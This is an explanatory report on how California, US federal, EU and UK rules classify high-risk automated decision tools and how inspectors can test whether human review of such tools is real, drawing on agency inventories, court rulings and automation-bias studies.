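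California's privacy regulations cover technology that processes personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", as quoted by the law firm Littler. Employers that use such technology for hiring have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Littler notes that even a simple rule that screens out applicants without a certificate may be covered. The head of personnel's points program could therefore fall under California's rules, even though New York's law does not cover it.

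Under California's regulations, a tool substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* warns that companies will claim human control when someone is just signing off hundreds of automated decisions a day. Such sign-offs fail the requirement to review other information, but the worry is reasonable because evidence of real review is hard to get.

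These laws would treat the Brooklyn shop's options roughly as follows:

| How the chain uses the tool | New York City | GDPR Article 22 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants unseen | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter approves each ranking without reading the CVs | Covered | Very likely covered | Covered |
| The score counts 40%, and two human scores count 30% each | Covered | Covered only if outcomes closely follow the score | Not covered if a person properly reviews each case |
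| The score counts 30%, and the human scores count 40% and 30% | Not covered | The same | The same |

Employers can't avoid the GDPR and California tests by relabelling the criteria, which is the easiest way around New York's, because relabelling changes neither the outcomes nor what the recruiter reads. But these two tests also exclude some tools that New York covers, including a score that counts for more than any other criterion but leaves a careful recruiter free to disagree. An inspector applying all three tests would do best to start by finding the stage at which applicants are rejected without anyone reading their files. All three give the same result there, and the evidence is a list of rejected applications that nobody opened.

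## Deciding which government systems count as high-risk

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) requires the state's technology department to report each year on the "high-risk automated decision systems" that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. California has twice surveyed its agencies, asking them to classify their own systems. No agency reported a high-risk system in the 2024 survey. In the 2025 survey, four agencies reported eight, of which six were in use. One was COMPAS, a tool for assessing prisoners that the corrections department had used for at least a decade.

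The definition of "high-risk" was the same both times, so the two surveys come close to giving two inspectors the same files.

### The definition in AB 302

A system must be an automated decision system before it can count as high-risk. AB 302 defines this as a process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. The output must assist or replace human discretionary decision-making and materially affect people. The law excludes spam filters, firewalls, calculators, databases and other compilations of data.

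The system is high-risk if the decisions have "a legal or similarly significant effect". The law describes these as "including" decisions that materially affect access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

New York City's rule can leave out a score that counts for 30% of a decision, but California's definition should cover it, because "assist" is a lower threshold than the city's "substantially assist".

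### From no systems to eight

In 2024, the California Department of Technology surveyed 204 agencies, with the definition printed on the form. *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reports that 198 replied and none reported having a high-risk system. The news site CalMatters found this surprising. Over the 2020 holidays, the Employment Development Department had paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after software from Thomson Reuters gave applicants fraud scores. About 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. The employment department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the software, so its 2024 answer may have been correct. The corrections department's answer is harder to defend, since it was using COMPAS at the time.

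When CalMatters asked about both tools, the state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, said that interpreting the law was up to the agencies. The California Department of Technology's guidance for agencies, *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Data Collection*, refers anyone who needs help interpreting the law to their own lawyers. AB 302 sets no penalty for a wrong answer. Agencies have to describe the data, risks and safeguards of each system they report, and have no further work to do if they report none.

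The results of the 2025 survey are in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, which came out in June 2026. This survey went to 182 agencies, fewer than before mainly because the department counted the California State University once instead of 24 times. It excused seven of them, and the other 175 replied. Ten agencies initially reported high-risk systems. After the technology department interviewed them, six withdrew their reports and four kept theirs:

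| Agency | System | Output | What the output affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | COMPAS | Levels of need, from a 74-question interview | Referral to treatment and other programmes |
| Corrections | California Static Risk Assessment | A score from 1 to 5, predicting felony arrest within three years of release | A 5 excludes a prisoner from community re-entry programmes |
| Corrections | Parole tracking system | A recommended response to a violation, or "retain" or "discharge" | Sanctions and the end of parole |
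| State University | Proctorio | A rating of a student's behaviour in an exam | Findings of cheating |
| State University | Turnitin's AI detector | The likelihood that AI wrote an essay | Findings of cheating |
| Employment Development | Thomson Reuters fraud detection | High, medium or low risk | Whether a claimant has to supply more information |
| Cannabis Control | Packaging analyser, in development | A possible violation | Whether packaging complies |
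| State University | Customised GPT, discontinued | Which job applicants meet the minimum qualifications | Who advances |

If we treat the 175 agencies as the same in both surveys, 171 (98%) gave the same answer twice. Yet Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0, because answering "none" for every agency without checking would have matched the 2025 list equally often. Some of the change reflects a few new systems rather than disagreement. For example, one campus only began developing the customised GPT in spring 2025. COMPAS is the clearest case of an inconsistent answer, because neither the wording of the law nor the use of the tool was new.

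KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* reports that the technology department attributed the longer list to its more thorough evaluation of the answers, including its meetings with agencies. But those meetings were with agencies that had already reported a system, so they can explain why seven systems came off the list but not why the corrections department reported COMPAS. Press coverage of the empty 2024 list may have prompted that report, or a different person may have filled in the form.

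The interviews could also correct only over-reporting. They gave agencies a chance to withdraw, but the department describes no interviews with the 165 agencies that reported nothing, so the list may still be too short. To find out, the department could pick 30 of the 165 at random and examine their software and contracts. If it found no high-risk systems, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 15 of the 165 had missed one, assuming its examiners recognise such a system when they see it.

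KPBS names several state AI projects that aren't on the list, including Poppy, an assistant for state employees, and pilots that help businesses file taxes or assist staff who work on homelessness. Their absence doesn't show that anyone broke the law, because a tool that drafts a letter may not influence any decision about a person. But Poppy also lets employees build custom AI tools, and the discontinued GPT on the list was a customised chatbot that one campus used on job applications. A department that gives its staff Poppy would need to know what they build with it before it could truthfully answer "none".

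### The four follow-up questions

The technology department says it derived its questions from the law, but they don't match it exactly:

| The department's question | Closest wording in AB 302 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Are the decision features enabled or used? | "used", or "proposed for use" | A disabled feature can still count if the agency has proposed using it |
| Are people materially affected in a legal or similarly significant way? | "materially impacts natural persons"; "legal or similarly significant effect" | The question merges two requirements |
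| Which areas are affected, "such as, but not limited to" the six? | "including" the six | None of substance |
| Is the output simplified and used for "immediate decision making", or more complex and part of a wider review? | "simplified output" used to "assist or replace" a decision | AB 302 doesn't require the decision to be immediate |

The question about immediate decisions is the most troublesome because it combines how simple an output is with how soon someone acts on it. Suppose an investigator spends a week on a benefits claim, and a "high risk" score is one of ten things in the file. Or suppose an AI system writes two pages ending in a recommendation to keep someone on parole, and an official signs it the same afternoon. Neither case fits the two options the department offered, because the first pairs a simple output with a wide review and the second pairs a complex output with an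 immediate decision. AB 302 should cover both, since scores and recommendations are on its list of simplified outputs and both assist a decision.

An agency that took the question literally could have removed most of the systems from the list. The employment department describes its fraud score as one of many factors and has people review all the output. The university requires human review of every flagged essay before any discipline, and corrections staff can override COMPAS. All three systems stayed on the list, so the technology department evidently didn't treat a wider review as an exemption. But an agency that reads the question next year, without an interview, might treat it as one.

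### The systems that agencies withdrew

The technology department agreed with the removal of all seven systems. In each case the agency wrote, in nearly the same words, that the system materially affected no natural person and had no simplified output that assisted or replaced a human decision. Most also gave a more specific reason, which an auditor could check:

| System | Specific reason | What an auditor could check |
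|---|---|---|
| Science Center's Avigilon control software | The decision features are off, and there are no plans to enable them | The settings |
| Institute for Regenerative Medicine's SentinelOne | It is a cybersecurity tool | The product manual and alerts |
| Health Care Access and Information's funding portal | It determines eligibility without AI, statistics or data analytics | The eligibility rules and code |
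| Department of Rehabilitation's case analytics and modelling | It only compiles data | Whether any output is about a single client |
| Caltrans's two traffic systems | They inform broad research | Who receives the results |
| Department of Finance's legislative bill analysis | None | Not clear |

An auditor can't tell from the name of the Department of Rehabilitation's system whether AB 302 covers it, because AB 302 covers statistical modelling and data analytics but excludes compilations of data. A chart of how many clients found work last year is a compilation, while a list of the clients most likely to drop out is a set of scores. An auditor could find out which the system produces by looking at a month of its output.

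Caltrans, the transport department, wrote that one of its systems doesn't "substantially assist" human decisions, but the word "substantially" isn't in AB 302. Adding it probably made no difference for traffic research, but an agency with a benefits tool could use the same wording to exclude from the high-risk category a score that plainly assists its staff.

The Department of Finance gave only the standard sentence about its bill analysis tool. The classification may well be right. A bill can affect millions of people, but only after legislators vote for it, so a summary of a bill is only indirectly connected to a decision about any particular person. But the published reason doesn't describe what the tool does, and an outsider can't check it.

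### Cannabis packaging and taxes

The cannabis analyser stayed on the list although its effect on people is also indirect. A user uploads a picture of a package, and an OpenAI model assesses whether it may break the state's rules against packaging that attracts children. The Department of Cannabis Control named business owners as the people affected. But a cannabis licensee can be a company, and AB 302 requires an effect on natural persons. To include the tool, an agency has to reason that a violation costs the company money and that the owner bears the loss.

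By that reasoning, a program that picks restaurants for hygiene inspections would also be high-risk. Perhaps it should be, but the technology department hasn't explained how indirect an effect can be and still count. One workable test would be whether the output is about an identifiable person or business. The cannabis analyser would then be high-risk but the bill analysis tool would not, and two auditors could apply the test by reading a few outputs.

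The department has also made it unclear which areas count. In its report, it says the six categories don't include other areas that high-risk systems might affect, such as "tax-related" systems. But "including" ordinarily introduces examples, and the department's own follow-up question treats the list as open. Unemployment benefits and cannabis licences aren't among the six either, yet the inventory includes systems for both. In the first example in its guidance, the department classifies a tool that recommends approving or denying benefits as high-risk.

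Suppose a state tax agency used a model to choose whose returns to audit. One lawyer could read the remark about taxes as permission to leave the model out, and another could cite the cannabis analyser as a reason to report the model. The department could settle this with one sentence in its guidance.

### The federal "principal basis" test

The US federal government has a higher threshold. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets rules for how agencies govern their AI. A use is "high-impact" if the output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, safety or access to employment. Agencies must test high-impact systems before deployment, assess their impact and monitor them, unless they obtain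 a waiver.

Some uses, including screening job applicants, are presumed to be high-impact. An agency can still decide that such a use doesn't meet the definition if an official documents this for the agency's chief AI officer.

Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. GovExec (2026) reports that 445 of these, or about 12%, were high-impact. Agencies decided that another 110 presumptively high-impact uses were not high-impact. The high-impact total would have been about a quarter larger if they had kept the label on all of those.

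The share with the strictest label was about 16% a year earlier, when the Biden administration's labels were "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". The words "principal basis" don't explain the whole fall, because the definition of "rights-impacting" used them too, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. Part of the fall comes from NASA, which went from 18 reported uses to 425, mostly because it began listing research projects. Only one of its uses is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%.

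The timing of other changes looks worse. In April 2026, agencies had to bring certain high-impact uses into compliance or stop them, and FedScoop found that some agencies removed the high-impact label from uses around then. They may have looked more carefully as the deadline approached, but the deadline also gave them a reason to remove the label.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the decision-making process. She seems right, because an auditor can check the case file to find out whether an official received a score, but has to reconstruct the official's reasoning to find out whether the score was a principal basis. A test of whether AI is part of the process would be close to California's "assist"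 wording, and would also cover many tools that have little effect on decisions.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has tried to make the high-impact standard more precise. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM complains that agencies were "overly cautious" about the standard. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) concludes that even a tool that ranks applicants is typically not high-impact, provided an official reviews the whole record, can trace each score to the job criteria and justifies the result using the applicant's own documents.

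Governments would therefore label the supermarket chain's ranking tool differently. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, it is high-risk no matter how carefully the recruiter reviews the list. California's guidance treats a very similar tool as high-risk because employees rely on its ranking. A federal agency using the tool could skip the testing, impact assessment and monitoring that the high-impact label requires if its recruiter reviewed the list carefully.

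OPM anticipates rubber-stamping. It calls the test "functional, not formal", and an agency must treat a tool as high-impact if officials in practice approve its output without reviewing the record. It also describes a sign auditors can look for, where an official's written reasons merely restate the AI's. An auditor could compare the two texts in 100 rejected applications.

But the agency picks the label before it has any rejections to compare. It describes a workflow in which officials review everything independently, and uses that description to avoid the monitoring that would show whether they do. OPM's model form commits the agency to revisit the decision if tests or audits show that the review isn't working, but that commitment has no effect unless someone runs them. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center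 for Democracy & Technology, who welcomed the clearer instructions but worried that tools with a large effect on outcomes would escape the safeguards.

The high-impact label also affects what the public can see. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use common commercial AI products without listing each use, unless they have determined that a use is high-impact. If an agency wrongly decides that its use of a commercial product is not high-impact, that use may never appear as a separate entry that the public can question.

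### When an outside auditor looks

In September 2026 the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, disagreed with its inspector general about a model it was piloting to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed the model was high-impact, while SBA managers said it wasn't, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026). The pilot wasn't in the agency's inventory. The SBA accepted the inspector general's recommendation to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses, but this didn't mean it agreed that the pilot was high-impact.

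California's employment department reported a broadly similar fraud tool as high-risk. The word "assist" in the state's definition makes that an easy decision. Under "principal basis", the SBA's managers could argue that a flag only starts an investigation, and the inspector general could answer that nobody would have investigated that borrower without the flag.

Outside audits have also found more basic faults in inventories. The US Government Accountability Office, or GAO, examined 20 federal agencies' lists for fiscal 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two lists included uses that the agencies later decided weren't AI. A later GAO review found that the SBA published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

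The Netherlands Court of Audit asked government organisations directly about their AI systems instead of relying on the national algorithm register. In October 2024 it reported that 70 organisations had disclosed 433 systems, of which only about 5% were in the register. The organisations supplied these answers themselves, so the true number could be higher. In a 2022 audit, the court chose nine government algorithms, examined them itself, and found that six did not meet its basic requirements.

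California's technology department could similarly start with the state's software contracts instead of the agencies' answers. Porat was right that a contract doesn't show whether or how an agency uses a product. But a contract for fraud scores or prisoner assessments would have given the department a reason to question an agency's answer of "none" in 2024.

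## Checking whether human oversight is real

A software contract can show that an organisation uses a scoring tool, but not whether the person who sees the scores ever disagrees with them. The AI Act requires human oversight for tools on its high-risk list, and the hiring tool stays on that list even when people oversee it. The inspector therefore has to find out whether the supermarket's recruiters can really overrule the ranking.

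Nobody can enforce this duty for hiring tools until December 2027. But courts and data protection regulators have already judged whether a person took part in a decision or merely signed it off, and researchers have tested how often reviewers catch a machine's mistakes.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

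| What the Act requires | Who is responsible | Evidence on paper | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop button or similar procedure | Provider | Manual, design file | Whether the system halts safely |
| The ability to disregard, override or reverse an output | Provider | Permission settings | Whether an override changes what happens next |
| Authority to override | Deployer | Job description, written policy | Whether managers discourage it |
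| Competence and training | Deployer | Course materials, attendance lists | Whether the reviewer learned anything |
| Understanding of the system and its output | Provider must make it possible | Instructions for use | Whether this reviewer understands them |
| Awareness of automation bias | Provider must make it possible | Warnings in the manual | Whether awareness makes any difference |

The stop control is the easiest to check. An inspector can start the tool on 200 test applications, press the button halfway through and see what happens. The Act requires the system to halt "in a safe state". That is simple if the tool has only produced a ranking that nobody has acted on. It is harder if a hiring agent has booked 30 interviews but told only 12 of the applicants, and stopping the agent can't recall rejections it sent overnight. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to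 oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people.

The inspector can test an override similarly, by having a recruiter move an applicant from 80th place to the shortlist and checking that an invitation goes out. Authority is harder to test because it depends on what happens to recruiters after they override the ranking. A written policy might allow recruiters to depart from the ranking, while the software requires a paragraph of justification each time they do and none when they agree with it. The inspector would need to try the software, interview staff and look at their performance targets.

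Companies may offer much less evidence than this. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams asked about Article 26 point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who manages the reviewer, but it provides very little evidence of the reviewer's competence.

A short interview would test understanding better. A recruiter who knows the tool should be able to explain roughly what a score of 62 is based on and name a kind of CV that the tool reads badly. But the recruiter can only know what the provider has passed on. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into questions for the makers of recruitment systems. They warn that the deployer may struggle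 to oversee a system if the software company that makes it doesn't know enough about the language model it uses from another firm. For example, a training course can't teach the recruiter why the model ranks one CV above another if nobody at the software company knows.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It doesn't require reviewers to be free of the bias, and a provider could argue that a warning in the manual is enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard this requirement is to enforce and criticises the Act's focus on providers, because design and context also cause the bias. For example, the supermarket chain, not the software company, decides how many applications a recruiter has to review in a morning.

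An excessive workload might breach Article 26 if "necessary support" includes enough time, but the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The software company could remove the doubt by setting a limit, such as 100 reviews per person per day, in its instructions for use, which deployers have to follow. The inspector would then only need to count the reviews. But software companies have little reason to set such a limit, since customers buy these tools to save time.

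Article 14 sets only one numerical requirement. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, as facial recognition does in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. An inspector can easily count the confirmations, but both people may have confirmed the match without checking it.

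Oversight is harder to document than most of the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer et al., 2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four raters sorted. They classed only 27 as directly addressing risks specific to AI, and the other 60 as process or documentation. Of the 12 requirements in Article 14, which covers human oversight, they put 8 in the AI-risk group.

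The four raters also agreed least about the AI-risk requirements. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.61 for that group and 0.73 for documentation requirements, and one pair of raters reached only 0.46 on the AI-risk group. All four worked at the same institution, had refined their instructions together on a pilot set, and only had to classify each requirement by type. Inspectors from different countries would probably agree less when deciding whether a company had met a requirement.

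### Reviewers at Uber and Ola

The GDPR limits "solely" automated decisions, so companies have long had a reason to claim that a person was involved. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on several such claims in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

One case concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged them, but the company said its staff in Kraków investigated such cases and two employees had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human role was little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had no chance to give their side. In the Ola case, the court treated the company's fraud scores and automatic deductions from drivers' pay as automated decisions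 too.

The court expected Uber to prove that the human review was real, and Uber couldn't. It didn't measure how often Uber's staff disagreed with the software. In the SCHUFA case later that year, the EU's Court of Justice looked instead at how strongly a bank relied on a score. An inspector could take the Uber court's approach and ask who the reviewers are, which files they opened and why they agreed with the tool. A company with diligent reviewers could answer fairly easily. But written reasons are weaker evidence than they were in 2023, because a language model can now produce 400 plausible explanations in a few minutes.

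Uber's largest fine over automated decisions came in a simpler case. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how, between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions* that only Meta has received a bigger fine. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed.

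*Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French data protection authority, explains that the decisions counted as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". An auditor can establish that from system logs, without judging how carefully anyone reviewed the decisions. The fine is therefore a strong warning to companies that have no reviewer, but it gives auditors little help in assessing a company whose reviewer approves everything.

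### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

UK law now covers token reviewers in more detail. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The one factor the Act requires people to consider is how far the decision relies on profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that specify when involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. They could presumably use this power to set a minimum review time.

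The same Act has a much easier test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. An auditor could check this by confirming that the "reject" button works, but the process would pass even if the reviewer had never pressed it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets out what it expects in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

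- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take the relevant data into account

These criteria apply to every decision about a person. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks because unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. The review must also come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it. An auditor could therefore fail a company that checks one rejection in 20, or one that reads CVs only after sending the rejections.

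The last criterion is the hardest to check. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager issues a warning after reviewing the data. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But the example assumes that the manager reviewed the data, and an auditor would have to find out whether that happened.

An older ICO statement is more useful for checking whether oversight is real. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports that the ICO advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, because their decisions may in effect be solely automated. Like the Amsterdam court, the ICO asked for proof of review and didn't treat agreement alone as a failure. It didn't specify what rate of agreement counts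 as "routinely".

The 2026 guidance isn't final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code, and in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, the ICO still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". The ICO has reason to want clearer rules, since its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations are inconsistent in how they implement meaningful human involvement.

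Failing the UK test also has milder consequences than it used to. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law used to ban significant automated decisions with narrow exceptions, but since 5 February 2026 has mostly allowed them with safeguards. A company with a token reviewer can therefore admit that software makes the decision, as long as it informs applicants, lets them contest the decision and gives them access to a person who can change it.

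This should make companies less tempted to pretend that a person decides. But the person who handles complaints can be just as inattentive as the one who approved the rankings, though they at least start with an applicant's explanation of what went wrong. The AI Act doesn't give companies this choice, since a high-risk system needs effective oversight even if the company admits that the software decides.

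### Experiments with reviewers

Several experiments have measured what reviewers do when a machine is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced about 46%.

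Bauer cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. This is a share of errors, not of diagnoses, so the clinicians could have made fewer mistakes overall with AI than without it.

Better AI can make human reviewers less careful and less accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters 44 CVs to assess with AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and assessed them less accurately than those with the worse AI. Checking a tool that is nearly always right can seem pointless. An inspector therefore can't treat a provider's excellent accuracy figures as evidence that the deployer's reviewers are paying attention.

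Reviewers may also adopt a tool's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between candidates for 16 kinds of job. Without AI, or with AI recommendations that favoured no race, participants chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. They weren't professional recruiters choosing their own future colleagues, so the figure may not carry over to a supermarket. But a recruiter who sees one good candidate ranked above another has little reason to suspect an error, because each choice looks reasonable by itself.

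Evidence from a real workplace is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a risk score helps staff decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They also had information that the software didn't, including what the caller had said.

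The hotline staff probably did better for that reason. A radiologist who looks at the same image as the software, or a recruiter who looks at the same CV, can only reinterpret what the software has already processed. Phoning some of the rejected applicants would help the supermarket's recruiters catch errors, but it would take much longer than clicking "approve".

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green compared the oversight required by 41 policies with research on what people can do, and concluded that people mostly can't perform it. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word. When something goes wrong, that official gets the blame instead of the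 people who chose the algorithm.

Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that research supports its plan for human oversight. The public could then review and reject the proposal. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this approach as an alternative to the EU's.

A defender of the AI Act can reply that it has other safeguards besides human oversight. Providers must also test accuracy, control data quality and manage risks, and Article 14 describes oversight as particularly important for risks that persist despite those measures. So a provider can't lawfully sell an inaccurate tool and leave the recruiter to correct its mistakes. The Allegheny study also suggests that people can catch errors if they have independent information and are willing to use it. And if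 a recruiter catches only one wrongful rejection in four, abolishing the review would still leave that applicant worse off.

That is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish human review, but Green's argument doesn't require abolishing it. Green objects to treating a reviewer as a safeguard without evidence that the review works. This objection applies to the Act in practice if inspectors accept certificates and job descriptions, but much less if they test reviewers. Green's proposal also depends on such tests, because an agency can't show that its oversight plan works until somebody has tried it.

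### A reviewer with 400 cases a day

Suppose the supermarket chain has set a cut-off score, and a reviewer at head office must confirm each rejection the tool proposes. The reviewer handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds with no breaks. According to the logs, the reviewer overrides 0.5% of the proposals, or two a day.

At first sight this looks like rubber-stamping. But a low override rate can also mean that the tool makes few mistakes. Let *e* be the share of the tool's proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct proposals that the reviewer overrides by mistake. Then

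override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If the reviewer never overrides a correct proposal, *f* is zero and the override rate is just *e* × *c*. Very different combinations of tool and reviewer give the same 0.5%:

| Wrong proposals per day | Share caught | Overrides per day | Wrongly rejected applicants per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 8 of 400 (2%) | 25% | 2 | 6 |
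| 40 of 400 (10%) | 5% | 2 | 38 |

The average of 72 seconds doesn't show whether the oversight is real either. Many applications may need only ten seconds because the applicant lacks a legally required licence, which would leave several minutes for the difficult ones. The inspector can check how long each case took if the system logs when the reviewer opened each file. Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If the reviewer spends close to 72 seconds on every case, or approves 50 in a row without opening a CV, the inspector has good reason to suspect a problem. But the inspector can't tell from the logs how many errors the reviewer missed.

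To find out, the inspector can plant errors, much as airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to test the staff. With the chain's cooperation, the inspector would add 50 invented applications that the tool plainly should not have proposed rejecting. For example, the tool's stated reason might be that a CV mentions no forklift licence when the licence is in the second line. No real applicant would lose a job if the reviewer missed the error. Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities, though a chain might dispute whether that extends to testing its staff without warning them.

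The planted errors should be rare. In an experiment with simulated baggage X-rays, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the inspector planted all 50 errors in one day, they would make up an eighth of a normal day's workload, and the reviewer might become suspicious. If the inspector spread them over ten days, they would make up just over 1% of the workload.

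Suppose the reviewer catches 12 of the 50, or 24%. Luck affects a sample this small, so the inspector should also calculate a 95% confidence interval. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives about 14% to 37%. The interval is wide, but all of it is below 50%, so the inspector can reject a claim that this reviewer catches most errors of this kind.

If the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, two overrides a day at a catch rate of 24% suggest about eight wrong proposals a day, of which the reviewer misses about six. The ends of the interval for the catch rate give a range of three to 12 wrongly rejected applicants a day. The estimate assumes that both overrides were justified, so the inspector should read those files as well. Counting how often the reviewer overrides correct proposals during the test would also be sensible, because someone who overrode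 everything would catch all 50 errors.

Planted errors work best for mistakes of fact. An inspector can't plant a wrong answer about which of two decent cashiers would be more pleasant to work with, because there is no agreed right answer. A reviewer who catches the planted errors may therefore still accept a subtle bias like the one in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. To detect that bias, the inspector would have to compare decisions about many similar applicants.

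### Is 24% a failure?

The EU AI Act doesn't set a threshold for effective human oversight. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", with measures "commensurate" with the risks, and that overseers have "appropriate and proportionate" abilities. Article 26 requires that they also have the "necessary" competence and support. The ICO's draft doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and the Amsterdam court and the Dutch regulator reached their conclusions without one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that defining effective oversight remains a challenge and predicts that testing for it will be complex.

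Whether 24% is too low presumably depends on how many errors the tool makes and how much each one matters. Missing three-quarters of the errors might be tolerable if the tool makes one a year, but not if it makes eight a day. Radiologists scored about the same when the software misled them, and few people would conclude from that experiment that the hospitals had broken the law.

A second test would show whose fault the result is. The inspector could give similar files to recruiters who don't see the tool's proposal, allowing the same 72 seconds per file. If they spot 40 of 50 qualified applicants, the proposals are probably misleading the reviewer, and automation bias is a likely cause. If they spot only 13, the tool isn't the main problem. The inspector should then repeat the exercise with five minutes per file. If the recruiters do much better with more time, the cause is probably the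 workload, which the chain controls. Otherwise, they may lack training, or the files may lack the necessary information.

The provider's own documents may also contain a figure that the inspector can compare with the test result. If the software company's risk assessment assumes that reviewers will catch 90% of wrongful rejections, and they catch 24% in the test, the inspector can ask for a correction without a general pass mark. A careful company could avoid this by leaving out the figure and writing only that reviewers "provide an additional safeguard".

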